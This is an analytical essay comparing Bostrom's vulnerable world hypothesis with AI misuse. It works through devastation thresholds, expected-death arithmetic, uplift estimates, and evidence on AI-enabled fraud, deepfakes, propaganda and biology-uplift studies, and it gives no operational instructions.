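# How large must the harm be? Easy-destruction risk and the breadth of AI misuse

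## What are easy-destruction risk and AI misuse?

Easy-destruction risk is the danger that some technology will make mass destruction so easy that a few malicious people could ruin civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he calls this situation a Type-1 vulnerability. AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, from petty fraud to an engineered epidemic. The two overlap in the case many people fear most, where a lone malcontent uses an AI system to learn how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but most other cases involve only one of the two.

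### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. A white ball is a beneficial invention, a gray ball is a mixed blessing or a moderate harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, some gray ones and no black ones. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about technology. People also cannot put a ball back in the urn, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

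To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. That is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and why, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. In the imagined history, sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would have been enough.

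Szilard could not give his colleagues a reason to stop publishing without spreading the secret. Even if he won over Einstein, Einstein won over President Roosevelt, and the United States shut down university physics, some of the idle physicists would work out why, and scientists abroad would discover the method for themselves. The government might try to confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries in the country, and after a few nuclear explosions it would probably have the political support to do so, but scraps of all three are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people with grudges and the merely curious would destroy many cities. Even in his optimistic ending, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities shoot anyone they catch with the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil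 wars until nobody is left who can put a bomb together.

The story is persuasive because the difficulty of making a bomb was a fact about nature, not a result of policy, and because secrecy, bans and confiscation each look weak once that difficulty is gone. It is not evidence that any such technology exists.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means a catastrophe well short of extinction but worse than either world war. The semi-anarchic default condition is his term for the present world order, and it has three parts.

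One is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Another is a limited capacity for global governance. States cannot reliably solve coordination problems with each other, least of all when vital security interests are at stake. The last is diversity of motives. Money, power, status and comfort drive much of what the world's many actors do, but a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

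The anarchy is only partial, and it exists within states as well as between them. Every well-run state tries to prevent murder, but murders still happen. A society can survive that rate of failure, but it could not if each murderer destroyed a city.

The argument from the apocalyptic residual depends on large numbers. Suppose, to invent some figures, that one person in a million would set off a homemade nuclear bomb if it were easy, and that five million people were able to build one. The expected number of bombers is five. If people decide independently of one another, the chance that there are none is about e⁻⁵, which is less than 1 per cent. If 500 million people were able to build one, the expected number would be 500. These people need not know each other or conspire, because the total harm is the sum of what each does alone. The expected number of bombers is the number of people who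 could build a bomb multiplied by the fraction of them who would set one off. Technology mostly changes the number who could. No one knows the fraction who would, though Bostrom thinks it would depend a good deal on whether a first attack had already given people the idea.

He does not say whether the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that catastrophe is inevitable, since the world might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. The ways out that he discusses at most length, extremely effective policing and effective global governance, are contentious.

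He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, typically states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have an incentive to do some slight damage, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation.
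- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after an imaginary physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm bring about devastation through bad luck.

The types differ largely in the motives they require. The Type-2 cases require only ordinary motives, because their incentives would move most people or governments in the same position. A Type-1 vulnerability requires very unusual motives, which turn up when enough people have the means to cause the harm. A Type-0 vulnerability requires no ill will, and Bostrom notes that it could be seen as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of villains required is zero.

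### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy usually divide the subject differently. By 2019 the prevailing practice was to sort the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division left a great deal out.

An accident, in this scheme, is a harm that comes from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse is people using AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention faked video and audio for political disruption, and autonomous drones used as flying bombs. Both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, the culprit or the faulty machine. The chain is often much longer, so they also propose a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make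 choices. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed reading, the interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, which helped to bring on the war and widen it, even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as they should.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. The Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad while they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

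A case counts as misuse if a person used the AI system in order to do harm. If a swindler uses voice software to imitate a woman's son and beg her for money, that is misuse. If a bank's voice assistant mishears a customer and pays the wrong person, that is an accident. If every bank drops its call-back checks because its rivals have dropped theirs, and losses slowly rise across the industry, the problem is structural, even though each separate theft is still misuse.

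Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keep a three-part division under slightly different names: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define malicious use as intentionally using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm. This is a little narrower than "unethical" use, because an employer who sifts job applicants with a crude and unfair program may be acting unethically without aiming to hurt anyone. Neither wording sets a minimum amount of harm. Bengio and colleagues also warn that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and the bank example shows why.

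The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objects more sharply to the older pair of terms, arguing in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that most of the danger falls between them. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone malicious wanted it. Krueger instead expects negligence, in which people know there is some risk and take it because they gain by doing so. One commenter on a related post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, pointed out that lawyers already use a finer scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. Others replied to Krueger that it is still worth asking whether anybody intended the outcome, at least partly because newcomers tend to assume that an AI catastrophe requires someone to intend it.

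Krueger is right about the gap, but it does little to weaken the idea of misuse, which sits at the intentional end of the lawyers' scale. His reply to a comment on the post matters more here. The commenter had defended "misuse" as a good label for people doing unsavory things with an obedient AI, and Krueger answered that we must distinguish doing unsavory things from causing human extinction. That distinction is about the size of the harm, which can't be determined from intent alone.

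### A condition and a kind of act

Type-1 vulnerability describes a level of technology at which, given a certain world order, devastation follows by default. The danger exists before anyone acts, as it does in a dry forest before anyone strikes a match. AI misuse is a category of events defined by the intent behind them, whatever their size, just as arson is arson whether it burns down a shed or a county.

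So one cannot identify a Type-1 vulnerability by counting crimes. A thousand frauds with cloned voices would all be AI misuse, but they would not show that devastation is likely, let alone extremely likely. A Type-1 vulnerability could also exist before any crime occurs, after the discovery of an easily made bomb but before its first use. Nor must the technology involve AI. Szilard's imaginary bomb, for example, uses a battery and no AI. The two categories can still overlap. If AI systems enabled anyone with basic training in biology to make and release a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions, that would be a Type-1 vulnerability, and every attack would be a case of AI misuse.

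### Risk estimates and uplift

The difference matters when estimating how large the risk is. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so a percentage is meaningful only with an outcome (what happens), a threshold (how bad it must be to count) and a period (by when, or how often).

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a risk estimate with every part specified, based on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) The outcome was a human-caused epidemic, the threshold was 100,000 deaths, and the period was a single year, which *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives as 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk at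 0.3 per cent. Changing any of these parts changes the estimate. For example, the same yearly rate gives a risk of about 3 per cent over ten years.

The definition of a Type-1 vulnerability sets the harm threshold at devastation. It also nearly fixes the probability of disaster once the vulnerability exists, so forecasters only have to estimate whether and when the world will enter that condition. AI misuse has no built-in threshold, so forecasters must choose one. Otherwise, they are estimating the probability that someone, somewhere, will do some harm with AI, which is already certain.

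Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the damage done, that is due to AI. It is estimated as the difference between two figures. The experts in the epidemic study also gave a forecast that assumed language models had acquired several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Under that assumption, their median rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. This is a fivefold increase, or an increase of 1.2 percentage points. Both figures are useful because a large multiple of a small number may still be small.

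*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* contains a similar calculation for attackers who work alone. Suppose AI raised by 10 percentage points the number of science and engineering graduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The paper estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the rise in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the yearly figure is an average over roughly 99 years with no such epidemic and one year with a very deadly one. Both sets of numbers are judgements based on expert opinion and a few historical cases, and the calculations don't make them more reliable.

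Analysts can estimate the harm from frequent crimes by breaking it into factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses four: how many actors attempt a given type of attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. With invented figures, 100 criminals who each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success cost their victims $10 million a year. AI can raise the chance of success, the number of attacks, or the value of the victims within reach, which the paper calls efficacy, volume and target uplift. If AI doubled both the success rate and the number of attempts and raised the damage per success by half, the yearly loss would rise sixfold to $60 million, because the increases multiply.

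Any estimate of the uplift from AI depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as what the release of a particular model adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies. The two measures can differ widely. If criminals already have a capable model, a slightly better one may add almost no risk, even though the uplift from AI as a whole is large.

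## How much destruction does a Type-1 vulnerability require?

A Type-1 vulnerability makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, so how much destruction it requires depends on what counts as devastation. Bostrom defines this as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. A disaster that killed few people but cut the world economy by 60 per cent for twelve years would count, and so would a plague that killed one person in six, even if the economy recovered within five years.

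### The bar in deaths and dollars

No disaster in modern history has been this bad. By Bostrom's estimate, 15 per cent of the world's population is more than double the share that died in the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War combined. His economic comparison is the Great Depression, which cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Output mostly recovered within a few years.

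World population is about 8.3 billion, so the threshold for deaths is roughly 1.25 billion, somewhat less than the population of India. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 forecasts world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates. The economic threshold, a fall of just over half, would mean losing more than $63 trillion a year, or more than $630 trillion over a decade. World output shrank by 3.0 per cent in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic, and grew by 6.5 per cent the next year.

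### Why Bostrom set it there

Bostrom wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic measures that would remove it. His example of really effective policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers send a drone or a police unit if something looks suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person per year the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That still holds on today's figures, which give about $1.16 trillion, or 0.9 per cent. The greater harms are to privacy and political freedom, and he admits that a bad government could use the same system to tyrannize people.

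Bostrom therefore looks for a harm so great that even people who hate these drawbacks would accept them to avoid it. He suggests that someone highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably still want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who values national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. Ordinary terrorism is far less destructive than this. Bostrom calls even the attacks of 11 September 2001 "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper, although public arguments about surveillance are mostly about attacks of that size or smaller.

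This reasoning supports a high bar, but not 15 per cent in particular. Destroying a region might kill 100 million people, a little over 1 per cent of humanity, and plenty of people would accept intrusive policing to prevent that. Bostrom's example therefore suggests a bar about a tenth as high as the one he stipulates. The higher bar is safer for his purpose, since anyone who would accept the Panopticon to save 100 million lives would also accept it to save 1.25 billion.

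Critics often take Bostrom to be recommending the Panopticon outright. A comment on one critique, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, replies that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a particular kind of black ball, such as a pathogen so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. His general claim is only that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

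He also mentions a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, on which the default result at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its potential. A catastrophe can be large enough for the first version but not for this one. If 15 per cent of humanity died, about 7 billion people would remain, as many as were alive in 2011, and they might well rebuild. Easily made nuclear bombs could devastate civilization without causing an existential catastrophe, since even the pessimistic ending of the Szilard story leaves survivors who might start again. The difference matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about the very long run, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether to accept a world government, because preventing 1.25 billion deaths is reason enough to accept one.

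### One attack or many

On Bostrom's account, a Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. "Moderate" is relative here and covers the loss of a city. The more destructive an attack is, the less easy it has to be. The threshold for destruction applies to the total harm, so no single attack has to reach it.

Bostrom works through three variations on the easy bomb. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the world is plainly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. This might not quite qualify as a Type-1 vulnerability. Terrorist groups with money, such as Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or Al-Qaeda in 2001, would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities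 would probably escape destruction. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that kills billions from a single point of release. Bostrom judges that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, and notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

The "event" in Bostrom's definition of devastation must be the whole wave of destruction. If each bombing had to meet the threshold on its own, easy nukes would not be a vulnerability, even though Type-1 is nicknamed after that example. Bostrom also says in a note that devastation in that scenario might take the combined efforts of hundreds of people, who need not coordinate. Calling hundreds of city bombings by strangers over several years one event may seem odd, but it is no odder than calling the Second World War one event. The bombings would have a common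 cause in the discovery, and each would probably encourage others.

Bostrom does not say over what period to add up the deaths. Without some limit, any steady cause of death passes the bar eventually. A crime that killed 500,000 people a year would reach 1.25 billion in 2,500 years, and nobody would call that the devastation of civilization. The economic half of the bar suggests a scale, because the loss must last for more than a decade. Adding up deaths over a decade or so would keep easy nukes in and the slow crime out. (Devastation by a great many slight harms is the Type-2b case.)

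### Expected deaths

A simple product expresses the trade-off between ease and destructiveness. Let N be the number of people able to carry out an attack, q the fraction of them who would try, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the number of deaths per success. Then

expected deaths = N × q × s × d.

Suppose that 1 billion people could make an easy bomb, one in a million of them would use one, every attack succeeds, and each bomb kills 1 million people. Then 1,000 people attack and 1 billion die. That is about 12 per cent of humanity, far more than any war has killed, but still short of the 15 per cent bar. Reaching the bar would take about 1,245 such bombs.

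With numbers this large, luck has almost no effect on the outcome. If people decide independently and the expected number of attackers is 1,000, the actual number will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100, so the chance of reaching 1,245 is negligible. If q were half again as large, at 1.5 in a million, the expected number would be 1,500 and the total would almost certainly exceed 1,245. That change in q takes devastation from nearly impossible to nearly certain, and nobody knows q nearly that accurately. Bostrom says only that it is plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter.

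The economic test looks much easier for easy nukes to pass than the test of killing 15 per cent of humanity. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city. If 300 bombs killed a million people each, 300 million would die, less than 4 per cent of humanity. To reach 15 per cent, each bomb would have to kill more than 4 million people, which only very powerful bombs in very large cities could do directly. But the loss of 300 major cities, the flight from the others, and a ban on glass and electricity could very well halve world output for a decade, and famine would add to the deaths.

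The table shows how many successful attacks it would take to kill 1.245 billion people at different levels of destructiveness. It also shows how many people would need to be capable of such an attack for that many successes to be 95 per cent likely, if one in a million of them attacks and succeeds.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Able people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,245 | 1.3 billion |
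| 10 million | 125 | 144 million |
| 100 million | 13 | 19 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 4.7 million |
| 1.25 billion or more | 1 | 3 million |

A technology has to be within reach of roughly one in six people at the top of the range, but only of a population the size of a large city at the bottom.

The product is only a rough guide, because deaths per bomb would fall as people fled the cities and attackers struck places already in ruins, while q would probably rise after a first attack. People also differ in their chance of success. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, models an attack as a chain of steps and assumes a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. If the chain is long, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, the culprit can quickly become more likely to be a weak one. For example, someone with a 50% chance of completing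 each step would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if the attack took ten steps, but once in eight if it took three, so removing seven steps would multiply s by 128.

The table also helps to explain why Bostrom expects little from efforts to reduce the number of malcontents. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He assumes that a new and easy weapon is about as likely to let an average person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation is then equally likely to fall in any tenfold range. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, a twofold range, which is about 0.3 of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. Risk therefore falls by 10 per cent if the possibilities span three tenfold ranges,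 and by 5 per cent if they span six.

### When one success is enough

For moderately easy bio-doom, the product is misleading because a single success is enough. Each able person succeeds with probability q × s, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − qs)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore about 1 − e^(−Nqs), where Nqs is the expected number of successes. This probability is about 10 per cent when Nqs is 0.1, 63 per cent when it is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 3.

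Suppose four willing teams complete the year's work every year, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. In moderately easy nukes, if each small bomb killed 100,000 people, the teams would kill about 200,000 people a year, or 2 million in a decade, about 1/600 of the bar. In bio-doom, civilization survives a year only if all four teams fail, so the same teams would have a 94 per cent chance of ending it in the first year and 99.98 per cent within three years. Even if each team had only a one in twenty chance of success, the chance over a decade would be 87 per cent.

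The physician John Sotos applies the same reasoning to the survival of whole civilizations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He defines E as the number of people or groups who control a means of ending civilization, and P as the chance that each of them uses it in a given year. The probability of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. To estimate E, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, and found about 180,000 that appeared on five or more. With that many people, the median survival time would be less than four years if P were one in a million, and nearly 400 years if P were one in a hundred million. These figures assume that a civilization-ending technique exists and that every one of these scientists could both make and deliver the weapon, so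 they estimate what would follow from such a discovery and are not evidence that one is coming.

### How likely is "extremely likely"?

Bostrom attaches neither a percentage nor a period to "extremely likely", and over a long enough time any constant risk becomes a near certainty. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives the case of 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilization, each with a yearly chance of one in a million of doing it. The median survival time is 231 years. By the same formula, the chance of collapse is 5 per cent after 17 years and 95 per cent after about 1,000, so this case is a Type-1 vulnerability over a millennium but not over a few decades. Bostrom allows that vulnerabilities can close when a defense appears, so a sensible reading is that devastation must be extremely likely before anyone finds one. The answer then depends on a forecast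 of defensive technology as well as on N, q and s.

Uncertainty about q makes "extremely likely" even harder to apply. Suppose the expected number of successes is equally likely to be 5 or 0.005, because nobody knows how rare mass murderers of this kind are. The chance of disaster is 99.3 per cent in the first case and 0.5 per cent in the second, so the overall chance is about 50 per cent. Putting the average number of successes, about 2.5, into the formula would wrongly give 92 per cent. A forecaster who is unsure how rare such people are can seldom say that disaster is "extremely likely" when a weapon requires only one success, unless N is very large.

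The figure of 15 per cent could also be called arbitrary. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, concedes that the threshold for threatening civilization is highly controversial and could be set higher or much lower, or measured differently. Small changes matter little. Lowering the bar to 10 per cent would reduce the number of bombs required, at a million deaths each, from 1,245 to 830, which rarely changes the verdict when q might be wrong by a factor of ten. Lowering it to one million deaths would change nearly every verdict, since a single bomb would meet it. The order of magnitude therefore needs a defense, and Bostrom bases his on the burden of the remedy. Less burdensome remedies can justify lower bars, as in the laws and company policies that govern AI.

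### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can cause ever more destruction, the trend that makes the hypothesis seem urgent. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he grants that Bostrom does not claim the world is already vulnerable. But he questions the belief, common among people in technology, that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes are making small groups more destructive. Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47,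 and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

One commenter replied that price is the wrong measure, because a thief pays nothing for a weapon. More generally, the missing trend is good evidence against a gradual increase in vulnerability but much weaker evidence against a sudden one, like the one Szilard's imaginary bomb would have caused. Data on the destructive power of individuals would have stayed flat until the week of that discovery.

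In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen explains why experience is a poor guide here. New weapons usually come from better understanding that directs the search, not from chance. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be unknown there and would seem absurd, but once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the planet alight.

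If the yearly chance of discovering an easy means of mass destruction had been 5 per cent since 1945, the probability of going 80 years without such a discovery would have been less than 2 per cent. If the yearly chance had been 1 per cent, the probability would have been 45 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence that black balls are not common, but it is hardly any evidence against occasional ones, and a single black ball would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

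It also matters why there has been so little destruction so far. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to technical limits, and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, low values of N and s have kept the world safe, and AI could raise both. If the main cause is instead that hardly anyone wants to cause a catastrophe, wider access would matter less. Past attacks do not settle this, since the same few failures fit either explanation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers possible sources of a jump, including mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, and factories that assemble products atom by atom.

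Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios favor more government, while others, such as a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow, favor less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom does not try to. He says little about the dangers of strong governance because he considers them already well known, and he offers no overall verdict. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. These measures would be worth adopting at a much lower estimate of the danger than the Panopticon would, because little is lost if the black ball never appears.

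## How wide a range of harms does AI misuse cover?

AI misuse ranges from a fake nude photograph of a classmate to an epidemic that kills millions. Bengio and colleagues sort malicious use into four groups: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They relied on evidence published before December 2025. Official fraud statistics and several biology experiments published since then have made the sizes of some of these harms clearer.

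### Why the category is so broad

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, did much to shape the category. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which covers both the blackmail of a teenager and a national emergency. They divided the subject into digital security (automated hacking), physical security (attacks with drones) and political security (surveillance and propaganda). They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, to make some new attacks possible, and to make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. All of these changes can affect small crimes as much as large ones, so Brundage and his co-authors had little reason to set a minimum size of harm.

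Later writers kept the broad range of misuse and treated the size of the harm as a separate question. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify risks by cause, including misuse, and separately by severity. The severity scale runs from harm to individuals to the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 830 million people. This threshold is much lower than Bostrom's because it counts everyone affected, not just the dead.

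### Fraud

The best official figures on AI-related fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all internet crime.

Few victims lose an amount close to the average. Investment scams made up less than a fifth of the AI-related complaints but 71 per cent of the losses. They averaged about $145,000 per complaint, compared with about $14,500 for the rest. In some of these scams, a fake video of a celebrity or chief executive recommends the investment. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints and lost 39 per cent of the money.

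The best-known large case is much bigger than any of these averages. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) of senior colleagues.

AI-related complaints accounted for 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses in 2025, but these percentages depend on what victims noticed. Investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion, of which only $632 million had a reported link to AI, and the FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realize AI was involved. The gap fits equally well with the simpler explanation that most swindlers did not use AI. If AI had played a part in every online fraud reported to the center, the losses would come to $17.7 billion, about twenty times the recorded AI-related losses. The count could also be too high for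 some kinds of fraud, since a complaint that mentions AI may concern a fictitious AI company and not a fake voice.

Even a perfect count would not measure uplift. If two-thirds of the victims would have fallen for an ordinary scam without AI, then AI would have added only about $300 million of the $893 million. Estimating uplift properly would require comparing similar scams with and without AI, which complaint records do not allow.

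### Blackmail and intimate images

Financial loss is a poor measure of some of the worst offences. The FBI received 214 AI-related complaints that also involved crimes against children, and the reported losses totalled $9,866, or about $46 per complaint.

Surveys give a better idea of how common this abuse is. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that somebody had made a fake intimate image of them without their consent. That is only about 350 people, but the same rate in a country with 100 million adults would mean 2.2 million victims. The survey may have missed victims who never learned that an image existed. But when the true rate is low, a few mistaken answers can also inflate the result. If one respondent in a hundred had misread the question and wrongly answered yes, nearly half of the reported cases would be false.

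Most victims of AI-made sexual images are women and girls, and some are children whose classmates used a "nudify" app. Blackmailers use these images too. In 2025, a teenager in Kentucky killed himself after extortionists threatened to spread an AI-made nude picture of him. Fake images can also drive their targets out of politics or journalism. An image may be humiliating even when people can tell it is fake, and sexual images of children are harmful whether or not anyone believes they are real.

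AI's share of this harm is probably large, because the apps need only an ordinary photograph and take no skill to use. This is an inference, because some abusers would have edited pictures by hand or spread real ones without the apps, and there is little systematic data on how many.

### Influence operations

AI's effect on persuasion is easier to measure, at least in experiments, because researchers can compare AI-written messages with human ones. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written political propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI-written messages about policy shifted opinion by 9 points, compared with 8 for human-written ones. The AI-written messages were about as persuasive as the human-written ones in both experiments, so AI's advantage to a propagandist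 would be lower cost and greater volume.

Outside the laboratory, the effects look much smaller. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only about 1 per cent of the material that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading was AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest one reason is that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and AI mainly cuts the cost of writing. People also have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in an experiment.

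The most famous case is the fake video of 2022 in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. He disowned it within hours and Ukraine kept fighting. At the other extreme, Grey and Segerie warn that democratic institutions might fail if sustained disinformation campaigns make collective decisions impossible. There is no good estimate of how likely that is. Disinformation can also do harm without persuading many people. In an election with 5 million voters and a margin of 10,000 votes, persuading 5,001 of the winner's voters (0.1 per cent of all voters) to switch to the runner-up would reverse the result.

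### Biological and chemical weapons

No biological attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of AI, so nobody can state a typical harm or count the incidents. The evidence consists of experiments that measure how much AI helps people with relevant skills, and models that use those measurements to estimate deaths.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic experiment. It gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading language models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not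 statistically significant.

The AI group did get somewhat further in most of the intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users found the models less helpful at the end than they had near the beginning.

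The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also tried. The models working alone often did better still. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew whether they were using AI, but the effect is large enough that these flaws probably don't explain all of it.

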